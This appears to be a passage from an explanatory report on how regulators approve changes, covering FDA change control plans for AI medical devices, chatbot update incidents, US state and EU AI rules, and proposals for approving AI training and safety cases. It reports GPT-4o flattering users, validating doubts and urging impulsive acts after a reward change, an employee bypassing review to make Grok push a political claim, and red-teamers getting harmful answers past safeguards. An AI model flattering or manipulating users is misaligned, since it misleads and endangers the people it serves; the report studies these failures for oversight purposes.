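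It is less convincing as a signal to the next developer. The government had presented the 2017 window as a one-time measure, but four years later it created a permanent one. The court struck down the permanent window but let the beneficiaries keep their clearances. A developer could reasonably conclude that a large and useful project will survive if it is far enough along, and that building quickly is safer than applying first. Debadityo Sinha of the Vidhi Centre for Legal Policy told the Hindustan Times that leaving open a route for a new notification weakens the principle of preventing harm.

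The 2017 scheme partly addressed this problem by excluding anyone who started work after a fixed date. The bench also barred new applications under either measure. But Mondaq notes that the Supreme Court kept its power to grant late clearance in individual cases, and suggests that developers without clearance could ask for it.

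## Medical AI in the United States: approving future changes in advance

A developer in India needed one clearance per project, but the maker of an AI medical device may want to change its product several times a year. Software for detecting disease in scans usually improves when its maker retrains it on more scans. Without retraining, it can get worse as hospitals buy new scanners or treat different patients. In the United States, the maker may need permission from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for each change.

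According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*, the FDA evaluates a device at one point in time and expects it to stay largely unchanged in use. Most AI devices reach the market through a 510(k) submission, in which the maker shows that its device is substantially equivalent to an existing one, known as the predicate. The maker must submit again before making any change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. The riskiest devices need premarket approval, and their makers must apply again for almost any change that affects safety or effectiveness. Makers decide for themselves whether a change requires a new submission, much as US reactor owners do, and keep their own records of smaller changes.

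Retraining often requires a new FDA review because its purpose is to change how well the device performs. Almarie, Gonzalez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2025) found in *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* that the FDA took a median of 151 days to clear AI devices through the 510(k) route in 2024. A maker that retrained every three months would have its next version ready before the FDA had cleared the last one. In Europe, the cost of reassessment often leads makers to sell devices whose models never change, according to *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation*.

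### The statute and the guidance

The FDA proposed a solution in a 2019 discussion paper, and Congress wrote it into law in December 2022. Under *Title 21—Food and Drugs § 360e–4*, a maker can change its device without a new application if the change is consistent with a predetermined change control plan that the FDA has already approved.

The statute also requires the device to be safe and effective without any of the planned changes, so a maker cannot get a weak product authorised by promising to retrain it later. Another maker applying for a similar device must compare it with the version that the FDA originally authorised. Otherwise, the second maker could use a version that had lost a little accuracy under its plan, a third could use the second maker's device, and the small losses could add up. A later version can serve as the comparison device, or predicate, only after the FDA has cleared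 it in a separate submission.

The FDA finalised its guidance for AI devices, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan*, in December 2024 and reissued it in August 2025. The reissue removed references to Biden-era AI policy, according to The FDA Group, a consultancy. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) describes the same three-part plan in the August version. Unlike the statute, the guidance is not binding.

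The FDA reviews the plan together with the device. If it cannot resolve its doubts about the plan, it may authorise the device once the maker withdraws the plan. Proposing a plan therefore carries little risk for the maker beyond extra work and perhaps a longer review.

### The three parts of a plan

The first part, the description of modifications, should list a limited number of specific changes that the maker can test. For each change, the maker should specify whether the software will update itself or a person will update it, whether all devices will get the same update or each hospital its own, and how often updates will come. The FDA accepts three main types of change: better performance from retraining on the same kind of data, compatibility with new equipment such as another brand of scanner, and better performance for a particular group of patients within the population the device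 already serves.

The second part, the modification protocol, explains how the maker will collect data, retrain the model, test it and release it. The maker sets the pass marks in advance. The test data must be separate from the training data and should generally come from different hospitals. The release section covers how the maker will tell users about an update and monitor the results, and whether it can return devices to an earlier version.

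The third part is an impact assessment of the benefits and risks of each change alone and of all the changes together. The protocol must also compare every new version with both the original device and the most recent version. US reactor owners compare each change only with the plant as it now stands.

A plan cannot change the device's intended use, meaning its general purpose, and the FDA thinks a plan should rarely change the patients or conditions for which doctors may use the device. The FDA may also refuse a change for a risky device that it would accept for a safer one. It will consider plans in which the software updates itself, but it suggests that makers set firm limits on those updates. Changing the plan itself usually requires a new submission, so a maker generally cannot lower a pass mark after missing it without FDA review.

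### An alarm in an intensive care unit

One of the FDA's invented examples is software that analyses heart signals, blood pressure and blood oxygen in intensive care and sounds an alarm when a patient becomes unstable. The maker wants to retrain it on more data to reduce false alarms. The maker's plan requires the false alarm rate to fall significantly and the software's sensitivity, the share of real emergencies it detects, to stay within a set margin of the original device's.

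The FDA gives no numbers, so suppose the original device detects 90% of emergencies and the margin is 3 percentage points. The new version must then detect at least 87%. In a test on 2,000 emergencies, it detects 89%. The 95% confidence interval goes down to about 87.6%, so the new version passes. With only 200 emergencies, the interval would have gone down to about 84.7%, and the new version would have failed with the same score.

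If the false alarm rate has also fallen enough, the maker can update the labelling, tell users, document the change and release the new version without a new submission. The comparison with the original device matters more with each update, because if each version were compared only with the one before, five updates could reduce sensitivity from 90% to 75% without any of them breaking the 3-point limit.

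In the FDA's second scenario, the retrained model is as sensitive as before but can also predict instability before it begins. The maker needs a new submission to advertise this ability because the plan neither listed the claim nor included a way to test it. This requirement seems right, even though the new ability could save lives. A test of how well software detects an emergency does not measure how often its predictions come true, and doctors who act on a false prediction might treat patients who would never have become unstable.

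The table gives three more of the FDA's examples.

| Device | A change within the plan | A change that needs a new submission |
|---|---|---|
| Software that helps doctors assess skin lesions | Running on more smartphones whose cameras meet a minimum standard | Using images from a thermal camera, or selling the software to patients |
| Software that recommends ventilator settings | Retraining for patients with a particular condition | The same retraining, but with a different reference standard from the one in the protocol |
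| Software that finds misplaced feeding tubes on X-rays | Detecting more misplaced tubes and working with more X-ray machines | Detecting collapsed lungs as well |

The ventilator example is the strictest. The plan listed the change, but the maker could not use the promised reference standard, which is the method for deciding the correct answer in each case. The FDA had agreed to the change only if the maker used that method.

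### When the new model fails, or the maker departs from the plan

If a retrained model misses its pass mark, the maker is supposed to record the failure and not release the model. Hospitals keep using the version they have, and the maker loses only what it spent on retraining.

The one exception is that the maker may run the test again if it investigates and finds that the cause of the failure, such as a corrupted data file, had nothing to do with the plan. But the maker makes this decision itself, and repeated tests make a lucky pass more likely. In the alarm example, a model that really detected exactly 87% of emergencies would pass about one time in 40. A maker that tested 20 such models, each on fresh data, would have about a 40% chance of getting at least one through. If it used the same test data every time, its developers could also learn what the data contained and design for it,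 so the FDA asks makers how they will prevent this. The record of failures would let an inspector see how many attempts came before a pass.

A maker needs a new authorisation before releasing a change that departs from the plan, unless the change is too small to need permission. According to the FDA, a departure would generally make the device "adulterated and misbranded", legal terms that cover devices without the required authorisation as well as contaminated or falsely labelled ones. Selling such a device is illegal, and the FDA can respond with measures such as a seizure or an injunction. A maker that decides not to make a planned change, or applies for separate permission instead, has not departed from its plan.

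The guidance has no equivalent of the English regularisation certificate for work already done. This is less harsh than it would be in construction, because withdrawing an update is usually much easier than removing a wall. A manufacturer could still have to replace a better model with a worse one while the FDA reviews the application.

Detection is the weaker point, because the FDA does not see the test results before the maker releases a planned update and does not intend to review the update again when the maker next applies for something else. It relies on the maker's quality system and records, which inspectors can check. Hung Hom showed how badly records can fail when nobody checks them at the time. Unlike a builder, the maker of an AI device can let an inspector repeat the test years later if it keeps the model and the test data.

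### Few makers use plans

Almarie and colleagues examined the public summaries of all 168 AI devices that the FDA authorised in 2024 and found plans for future changes in 28 of them (16.7%). About 12% of the radiology devices had plans, compared with 30% of the others. US makers included them for 24% of their devices, and foreign makers for 11%. The study would have missed any plan that a summary did not mention.

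The final guidance came out only in December 2024, so low use that year is not surprising. But Patryk Dabek of the Washington University School of Medicine and colleagues studied devices from 2023 to 2025 and found that most makers were still not using change control plans, which they called a "missed opportunity", according to RAPS's *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*. IntuitionLabs, a technology vendor, reports that 10.2% of new AI clearances included a plan by 2025.

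The FDA's list of AI devices had 1,614 entries in September 2026, according to IntuitionLabs' *FDA AI Medical Device Authorization Pathways*. The share with plans for future changes is probably lower across the whole list than among recent devices, because the FDA authorised hundreds of the listed devices before such plans became part of the law.

Almarie and colleagues suggest that makers are unsure how to put the plans into practice. Complexity may also matter. The International Medical Device Regulators Forum, which published its own principles for plans in August 2026, warned that they make the first review more complex for both sides. It added that differences between countries could make things harder for makers that sell in several of them (Al-Faruque (2026), in *IMDRF details key principles for regulators to adopt PCCPs*). That might partly explain the lower use among foreign makers.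 A company that updates its model every three years may prefer to wait five months for a new clearance.

One published example of such a plan covers Fibresolve, software that helps doctors diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a scarring disease of the lungs, without invasive tests. According to *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System for the Non-Invasive Diagnosis*, the updated version had to meet the same targets as the original for sensitivity and specificity (the share of people without the disease whom it correctly clears). It also had to do no worse than the original for subgroups of patients, and no patient's data could appear in both the training and test sets.

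### Criticism of the plans

The main criticism is that a plan covers only changes the maker can foresee when applying for approval. *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation* notes that makers of innovative AI devices often cannot foresee their changes. But this limit also makes the approval meaningful, because a plan that allowed unforeseen changes would have no test for them, and the FDA would be trusting the maker rather than approving a change.

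Poor disclosure is a more practical problem. Only 29% of the summaries that Almarie and colleagues read gave both sensitivity and specificity, and only 15.5% reported the patients' race or ethnicity. Without the original figures, doctors cannot tell from the summary whether a later version is better, or for whom. In an earlier review that they cite, nearly a fifth of AI devices on the US market were advertised as having abilities beyond their authorised uses, so some makers may also stretch the limits of a plan.

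There is little evidence on whether devices with plans are safer or more dangerous than others. Almarie and colleagues did not examine recalls, and so few plans are in use that a difference would be hard to detect.

Regulators elsewhere are nevertheless adopting the idea. The proposed reform of EU device law includes similar plans, and the EU AI Act already lets providers make changes they defined in advance without a new assessment, as *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* explains.

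### What makes the method possible

Advance approval works for these devices partly because each has a narrow intended use. Feeding tube software has to find misplaced tubes, so the maker and the FDA can agree on a list of the mistakes that matter before anyone retrains the model. That list would be much harder to write for a general-purpose chatbot.

The device's error rate must also be measurable, so that the FDA can approve a numerical limit and leave the maker to show that the changed device meets it. A number leaves less room for argument than the reactor rules' standard of "minimal" increases.

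Measuring errors requires a reference dataset, a set of cases with known answers that the developers have not used for training. The right answers can be hard to get, even in medicine. If doctors supply them and tend to miss the same unusual cases as the model, the model will look better than it is. The FDA asks makers how they will account for this. Test data also goes out of date as patients and equipment change, so makers have to refresh it without making the test easier.

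Updates are also easy to undo, which helps. But a bad one can reach many hospitals at once and do a lot of harm before anyone reviews it, so a test before release is much more valuable than an audit afterwards. A pre-approved plan provides that test without the delay of a new submission, but the manufacturer decides whether the update passes.

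## Changes to released AI models: two incidents and the current rules

The maker of a medical device with a pre-approved change plan has to test each update against pass marks that the FDA has seen. Companies that run general-purpose chatbots write their own tests and judge the results. In spring 2025, OpenAI and xAI each released a change that they had to reverse within days. OpenAI had reviewed its change and decided to release it, while xAI said that an employee had bypassed its review.

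### OpenAI's update to GPT-4o

GPT-4o was the standard model in ChatGPT at the time, and OpenAI had released five major updates to it in about a year, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). To make an update, engineers change the training configuration, train the model on examples of good answers, and then use reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model writes answers, a set of reward signals scores them, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. The signals measure things like correctness, safety and whether users like the answer, and the weight on each signal affects how the finished model behaves.

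The April 2025 update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, changed how the model used its memory of past conversations, and gave it fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it alone, but the company's early assessment was that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping the model from flattering people.

An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose the main signal gives an honest answer 8 points and a flattering one 6, while user ratings give them 5 and 9. If one change puts 20% of the weight on user ratings, the honest answer still wins by 7.4 to 6.6. If a second change adds another 20%, for a total of 40%, the flattering answer wins by 7.2 to 6.8. An engineer who tested either change alone would see no problem.

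OpenAI then reviewed the combined model in four ways. It ran automated tests of skills such as mathematics and coding. Expert staff chatted with the model to see how it felt to use. Safety tests, which could block a launch, mostly covered malicious users and high-stakes questions about subjects such as suicide. Finally, a small number of ChatGPT users tried the new version.

The automated tests looked good and the trial users seemed to like the model. Some expert staff said that it felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and did not explicitly report sycophancy. OpenAI had discussed that risk before, and its published guidelines for model behaviour discourage flattery, but it had no launch test for sycophancy. Managers chose to rely on the test and trial results over the expert staff's impressions.

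The user trial was probably weaker evidence than it looked. The new signal trained the model to earn thumbs-ups, which were also one of the trial's measures, so a flattering model would have done well on both. Only the expert staff judged the model by something other than its popularity with users.

OpenAI started the release on Thursday 24 April and finished it the next day. By Sunday it was clear that the model was validating people's doubts, fuelling their anger and urging them to act on impulse. Staff changed the system prompt late that night to limit the damage. On Monday 28 April they began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours. Restoring it was much easier than breaking out a slab, but OpenAI could not undo what people had already done on the model's advice.

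In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI promised to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. In a later, longer explanation, it promised to add sycophancy tests, try some updates on volunteers first, and announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations. It also said it would block a launch over problems such as deception or unreliability, even if the evidence was only qualitative and the user trial looked good.

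OpenAI kept at least one of these promises, since its August 2025 safety report on GPT-5 included sycophancy results. The promise to let testers' doubts stop a launch matters more, but it is harder to check because companies seldom announce updates they decide not to release.

### An unreviewed change to Grok

One version of Grok, xAI's chatbot, replies to posts on the social network X. At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on Wednesday 14 May 2025, somebody at xAI changed its system prompt. Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa when answering questions about baseball, video games and a streaming service. Newsday (2025) reported that xAI fixed the fault the same day but did not explain it until late on Thursday.

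In an explanation that VentureBeat reproduced, xAI said an "unauthorized modification" had told Grok to give a specific response on a political topic, and that the person responsible had circumvented its code review for prompt changes. The company did not name the employee or describe how they had avoided the review.

xAI had already had a warning in February, when an employee instructed Grok to censor criticism of Donald Trump and xAI's owner, Elon Musk. Igor Babuschkin, one of xAI's founders, said then that the employee had not asked anyone at the company for confirmation. So either xAI had no effective review in February and later introduced one that an employee could bypass, or it already had that same review in February.

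In May xAI promised to prevent employees from changing the prompt without review, publish its prompts on GitHub, and have a team monitor Grok's answers around the clock. Less than two months later Grok was posting antisemitic remarks on X. According to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), the company traced the posts to a 7 July update that changed code that fed into the chatbot and restored a set of old instructions. The update was live for 16 hours before xAI disabled the bot.

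The monitoring team does not seem to have made xAI much faster than it had been in May. It is harder to tell whether the new review checks worked. xAI did not call the July update unauthorised, so the checks may have stopped lone employees from changing the prompt but missed an ordinary code change that altered it as a side effect.

xAI kept its promise to publish prompts only in part. The software developer Simon Willison, in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, pointed out that a sentence xAI blamed for the July episode did not appear anywhere in the published history of its prompts. He suggested that xAI should make the public copy update automatically whenever staff changed the real one. Until then, an outsider comparing published versions was in much the same position as an engineer with Hung Hom's inaccurate drawings.

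A few days later xAI did publish further corrections to the prompt (Willison, 2025), and in November the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025) found that xAI was still releasing prompts regularly. But in April 2026 Willison (2026) wrote that Anthropic was the only major AI company publishing the system prompts of its chat products. xAI may have stopped by then, or he may not have counted it.

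### Three changes to Claude Code

Anthropic also made several bad changes in 2026 to Claude Code, its tool for programmers. None of them was a safety failure, but Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes the company's reviews in unusual detail.

On 4 March Anthropic shortened the model's default thinking time because long pauses had made the program look frozen. The company expected a slight loss of intelligence based on its tests, but users noticed a larger one and complained. On 26 March the company tried to save users money by deleting the model's earlier reasoning when a user returned to a session after an hour away. A bug made the program delete the reasoning again at every later turn, so the model kept losing the record of why it had done things. Several human and automated reviews, a range of tests, and use by Anthropic's own staff all failed to catch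 the bug. On 16 April the company added a line to the system prompt telling the model to keep its answers short. Weeks of testing had shown no harm, but a broader set of tests later showed a 3% drop on one measure.

| Change | Review before release | Time until the company acted |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update, April 2025 | Automated tests, expert checks and a user trial | 4 days, and about a day more to finish the rollback |
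| Grok prompt, May 2025 | Avoided by an employee | About a day |
| Grok code update, July 2025 | Not disclosed | 16 hours |
| Claude Code, less thinking | Internal tests | 34 days |
| Claude Code, deleted reasoning | Code reviews, tests and staff use | 15 days |
| Claude Code, shorter answers | Weeks of internal tests | 4 days |

All six changes were easy to undo once the companies knew what was wrong. Grok's faults were absurd enough for anyone on X to notice, and they lasted for hours. Two of Claude Code's faults were subtle and lasted for weeks, partly because the changes affected different users on different schedules and the complaints at first looked like ordinary variation in feedback. A change that slightly weakened a safeguard would probably be more like these two, and fewer users would complain about it.

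Anthropic promised to run a broad set of tests on every change to Claude Code's system prompt, to test the effect of each line, and to release changes more gradually if they might make the model less capable. It also said more of its staff would use the public version of the program, because they had been using a different one.

### What California and New York require

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers frontier models, which it defines as general models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, counting any later fine-tuning. California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* requires a developer to publish a transparency report before or when it releases a new frontier model or a "substantially modified version" of an existing one.

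The report covers basic matters such as intended uses and restrictions. Large developers (annual revenue above $500 million) must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, roughly the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion of damage. Neither the report nor the model needs state approval. An earlier version of the bill would have required independent audits from 2030, but legislators removed that requirement, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025).

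The section sets no test for "substantially modified". Instead, a large developer must explain in its published safety framework how it decides when a modification is big enough to need a report. Owners of British nuclear sites also screen changes against criteria they write themselves, but ONR inspects how they apply those criteria and can demand to approve a change. Smaller frontier developers do not have to publish a framework, so they can decide without written criteria.

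This rule was not yet in force during the 2025 incidents and probably would not have covered them. OpenAI expected its GPT-4o update to be fairly subtle, so it had little reason to call it substantial. The Grok change altered the deployment configuration, not the model, and a new system prompt probably does not create a modified version of a model. The definition of a frontier model mentions fine-tuning and reinforcement learning but not prompts, which suggests that legislators had training in mind.

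The law defines deployment as making a model available to a third party, so a company that retrains a model only for its own researchers does not have to publish a report. A large developer must still send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that it chooses. The summaries are confidential.

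New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act now closely follows SB 53. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026), and it takes effect on 1 January 2027 (New York State Senate, *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, 2026). The amendment text published by the New York State Senate uses the same phrase as SB 53, "substantially modified version", and the same definition of deployment. Developers send their internal-use summaries to a new office in the Department of Financial Services every three months, unless the office agrees to a different schedule.

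One provision of the New York law resembles licensing. It bars large developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file. But the statement covers the company's owners, addresses and contacts, so retraining the model does not affect it. The new office can write regulations and might use them to define a substantial modification.

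Both states fine large developers that break the rules, up to $1 million for a violation in California and up to $3 million for a repeated violation in New York. A developer can be fined for breaching its own framework, which gives a voluntary promise some legal force. Gluck points out in *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act* that neither law explicitly requires any particular test.

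### What the European Union requires

The EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems, such as software for choosing job applicants or diagnosing patients, to pass a conformity assessment before sale. They need a new assessment after a substantial modification, meaning a change that the provider did not plan for in the first assessment and that either affects the system's compliance with the Act or alters its intended purpose.

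If a system keeps learning after release, changes that the provider determined in advance and documented in the first assessment do not count as substantial modifications. This resembles the FDA's change plans, but for many high-risk uses, including hiring, the provider carries out the assessment itself, so it may be approving its own list of future changes. An outside body takes part in assessing other products, including many medical devices.

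The Act originally set August 2026 as the date for most of these duties. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until December 2027 at the latest for most systems and August 2028 for those built into products such as medical devices.

General-purpose models like GPT-4o come under separate rules. The strictest apply to the most capable models, which the Act describes as posing systemic risk. The Commission's July 2025 guidelines treat a provider's further training of its own model as part of that model's life, so an update does not normally count as a new model. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice fills much of the gap this leaves. Providers can show that they comply by following the code or, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), by other means.

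Companies that sign the Code's safety chapter give the EU's AI Office a Model Report before placing a model on the market, as the law firm BCLP explains. The report must contain the system prompt, according to a passage that the Future of Life Institute quotes. The company must update the report when it has reason to think a change has undermined its case that the risks are acceptable, for instance because further training or new tools have made the model more capable. If the change was deliberate, the company must finish the new risk assessment and the updated report before releasing the changed model.

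This comes closer to prior review of updates than anything in the American state laws, but the AI Office does not have to approve the report it receives. The company also decides whether a change has undermined its own case. The Code mainly covers weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and large-scale manipulation. A chatbot's flattery might count as manipulation, but OpenAI would have had to recognise the problem first.

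The rules for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025. The Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026, including by recalling a model. Providers of models already on sale when the rules began have until August 2027 to comply (Hill, 2025, *EU publishes General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*).

| Rule | What it requires when a model changes | Internal use | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
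| California's SB 53 | Publication of a report, if the developer considers the change substantial | Confidential summaries to the state | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | The same | Confidential summaries to the state | January 2027 |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | A new assessment after a substantial modification, in many cases by the provider itself | Counts if the company uses the system for a high-risk purpose | August 2026 originally, with a delay proposed |
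| EU Code of Practice | An updated report to the AI Office, before release if the change was deliberate | Companies assess risk throughout the model's life, but the first report is due only on release | Enforcement of the underlying rules since August 2026 |

### Federal access and the MONITOR Act

The US federal government had no comparable law in 2026, but it intervened in particular releases. In June an executive order called for a voluntary framework under which companies would give the government access to their top models up to 30 days before release. The order said that it created no licensing requirement. On 12 June the Commerce Department nevertheless used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. They returned on 1 July. OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's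 New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes the result as licensing in practice.

The framework is for releases, and outsiders cannot easily tell whether it also covers updates. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026) reports that the administration was still refusing to release information about it in November. A full 30-day review of every update would be a heavy burden. GPT-4o's five updates in its first year would have required up to 150 days of review, and Anthropic made its three changes to Claude Code within about six weeks.

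The withdrawal of Anthropic's models shows that the government can act against a model after its release. It could presumably do the same if an update made a model more dangerous, but only after officials learned about the change. No federal law requires the company to tell them.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. It is one of three major proposals members of Congress had put forward by early December 2026, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. None has passed, and any of them would need President Trump's signature.

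The effect of the MONITOR Act on updates would depend on what counts as a release. If only new models counted, a company could win approval for a modest model and then make it much more capable through further training. If every update counted, the regulator might soon have a queue like that of England's Building Safety Regulator, with minor changes to tone waiting alongside major gains in ability. A second proposal, the SAFE AI Act, would place government evaluators inside AI companies, where they could more easily notice updates and unreleased models. That bill is still a discussion draft.

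### Changes to the safety frameworks themselves

California lets a large developer define "substantially modified" in its own safety framework, so by revising the framework a company can change which of its later updates need a report. The NRC closed a similar gap for reactor owners in 1999 by stating that a new analysis counts as a change. California requires a developer to publish a materially modified framework, with a justification, within 30 days of the change, so the company can act on the new version before publishing it.

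In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute found that the largest AI companies had weakened key safety commitments, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). In September, Zhu's *Silent Revision* (2026) examined how many such changes a reader could have learned about from the companies themselves. Zhu collected every public version that could be found of 12 developers' frameworks, along with the changelog or announcement that came with each revision.

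Zhu compared 12 pairs of consecutive versions and traced 710 commitments through them. A change counted as material if it altered the commitment's scope or threshold, who had to act, how firm the obligation was, what the company would disclose, or what would follow from a test result. Zhu then asked whether someone who read only the company's account of the revision would learn that the commitment had changed, and in which direction. The answer could be yes, no, or only vaguely, as when a company writes in its changelog that procedural commitments changed but not how.

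This gives two rates:

strict rate = (changes not mentioned + changes mentioned vaguely) ÷ all material changes

lenient rate = changes not mentioned ÷ all material changes

Anthropic made 86 material changes between versions 2.2 and 3.0. The company identified 28 of them in its account, mentioned 31 vaguely and left out 27. The strict omission rate, which counts vague mentions as omissions, is 67% (58 of 86). The lenient rate, which counts only the changes left out entirely, is 31% (27 of 86).

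| Revision | Material changes | Strict rate | Lenient rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 1.0 to 2.0 | 79 | 56% | 15% |
| Anthropic, 2.2 to 3.0 | 86 | 67% | 31% |
| OpenAI, Beta to 2 | 42 | 57% | 24% |
| Google DeepMind, 2.0 to 3.0 | 32 | 75% | 41% |
| Google DeepMind, 3.0 to 3.1 | 27 | 48% | 11% |
| Meta, 1.1 to 2 | 81 | 67% | 42% |
| Microsoft, 1 to 2026 | 21 | 86% | 62% |
| Naver, 2024 to 2.0 | 24 | 71% | 25% |
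| All eight | 392 | 64% | 30% |

The other four pairs were xAI's, and xAI published no account of any of its revisions. Companies also changed the text of nine files but kept the same web address or version label. The changes were material in two of the nine.

Some of the omissions would matter to a regulator. Google DeepMind's framework had defined one danger level partly by an example, a doubling of the pace of AI research compared with 2020 to 2024. The new version dropped this figure, while the announcement said the company had "sharpened" its capability levels. Anthropic's account of version 3.0 did not mention that the company had dropped a commitment to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards.

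Companies were also less likely to report loosening a commitment than tightening one. On the strict measure, their accounts did not identify 70% of the changes that weakened, removed or relocated a commitment, compared with 52% of those that strengthened one. Zhu does not infer that anyone meant to hide changes, since changelog writers may be keener to describe new measures.

Zhu found that 75% of changes to existing commitments weakened them. That figure leaves out 173 new commitments that the companies added. If each of those counted as a strengthening, the share of weakenings would fall to just under half. A new commitment does not necessarily make up for the loss of an old one, but a reader who saw only the 75% might think that the frameworks were mostly shrinking.

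The strict rate of 64% also leaves out five Anthropic revisions that the company published with a redline, a marked-up copy showing every edit. Zhu counts these as fully disclosed and traced only one of them, which contained five material changes. If the other four contained about as many, including all five revisions would lower the rate to about 60%.

The coding is another weakness. A Claude model did the first pass, and other runs and models checked it, but Zhu was the only person who coded or adjudicated the changes. When two more Claude models coded a sample of 50, they often differed on whether an announcement was clear or vague, but mostly agreed about which changes a company had not mentioned at all. The lenient rate of 30% is therefore the more reliable of the two.

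Publishing a justification has not obviously helped. The strict rate was 60% for the three revisions before SB 53 took effect and 67% for the five after it, but these are too few to show a trend. The EU Code requires more than California does. Its signatories must include a changelog with each framework update and send the update to the AI Office within five business days. But a changelog can also be vague, and Zhu proposes requiring companies to list every material change and its direction.

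A redline would take almost no effort and meet most of that requirement, although it does not show which edits matter. Anthropic has published redlines for five of its seven revisions, but not for the largest, from version 2.2 to 3.0.

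## How approval rules could apply to AI training and deployment

AI companies largely decide for themselves whether a change to a model needs outside attention. Researchers and legislators have proposed stricter rules, but most cover a company's first request to train or release a new model. Fewer people have worked out what should happen when the company later changes that model.

### Approving training runs and releases

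Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, described a gradual route to prior approval. Companies would start by notifying the government before a frontier training run, meaning one of the largest yet, which at the time meant a threshold of 10^26 computing operations. Regulators could later require a risk assessment before each run, perhaps as a safety case describing the abilities the company expects, its security measures and its planned tests. "In time, this could even take the form of preapproval from regulators", Belfield wrote, comparing it with the approval required for rocket launches and some dangerous biological experiments. Before release, regulators could also demand more tests, stronger safeguards or further training.

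These steps apply to new runs and new releases. An update that used little compute would presumably fall below the threshold, even if it greatly changed the model's behaviour.

*Certified Safe* (Salvador, 2024) proposed a fuller scheme, modelled on how the US Federal Aviation Administration certifies new types of aircraft. Before training, the company would need an authorisation that fixed the model's details, the timetable, a forecast of the model's abilities and the security measures. It would then test the model at checkpoints, which are saved copies of a partly trained model. If the results fell outside an agreed tolerance, the company would have to revise its forecast and perhaps tighten security. The regulator could pause the run in extreme cases, for instance if the model matched the best existing models when training was only a third complete. Because the forecast is part of what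 the regulator approved, a run could depart from its approval even if nobody changed the training configuration.

After training, the company would run an agreed set of tests and receive a document listing the permitted forms of deployment. Any other deployment would be illegal. Under Salvador's proposal, a company that fine-tunes a released model to fix a newly discovered danger would notify the regulator, and deployment "should not generally be paused" while somebody repeats a sample of the tests. That seems sensible for an urgent fix. But fine-tuning just before approval would require repeating a large sample of all the tests, so a company could save effort by getting approval first and describing its later improvements as fixes.

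Several bills in the US Congress would instead give officials the power to stop a model. According to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026), the FRONTIER Act as introduced in July would have let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development over an "imminent catastrophic risk". The AI Kill Switch Act would require developers of advanced systems to maintain a way to shut them down. Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026) reported that in September Senate negotiators also wanted a power to block unsafe models. Officials could presumably use some of these powers against changed models as well as new ones, but only if they found out about the changes.

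### Safety cases that have to last

In *Safety cases for frontier AI*, Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) proposed that developers write a safety case before a major decision, chiefly whether to deploy a model. An independent party would review the case, and a board of directors or a regulator would make the decision. Their sample case is meant to show that a model's limited capabilities keep its chance of causing an event that kills 1,000 or more people below 1 in 10 million per year.

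The sample case also expires once the model passes certain limits, and the developer must then write a new one. The limits allow for a year of expected gains from better prompting and supporting software, and for further training using roughly 10% of the original compute. Changes within them need no individual review. Compute is a crude measure of change, though, because a new reward signal like the one that made GPT-4o flatter its users can probably alter a model's behaviour with far less than 10%.

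When a model is capable enough to be dangerous, the safety argument has to rest on safeguards. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025) wrote such an argument for a hypothetical AI assistant in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*. Before and after release, hired testers try to get harmful answers past the safeguards. The developer records how long this takes and uses the times to estimate how many malicious novices would persist and how much harm they would do. The estimated harm has to stay below a threshold for at least the next month, because the developer assumes it may need a month to correct a problem.

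In this example, the developer updates the assistant and its filters every 24 hours, training them on newly discovered ways around these safeguards. No reviewer could approve each version, so she would have to approve the method, meaning the testing, the threshold and the promise to act in time. This resembles the FDA's change plans for medical devices. The case also includes a claim that the safeguards will stay in place and remain effective, so the developer could not use a daily update to weaken them.

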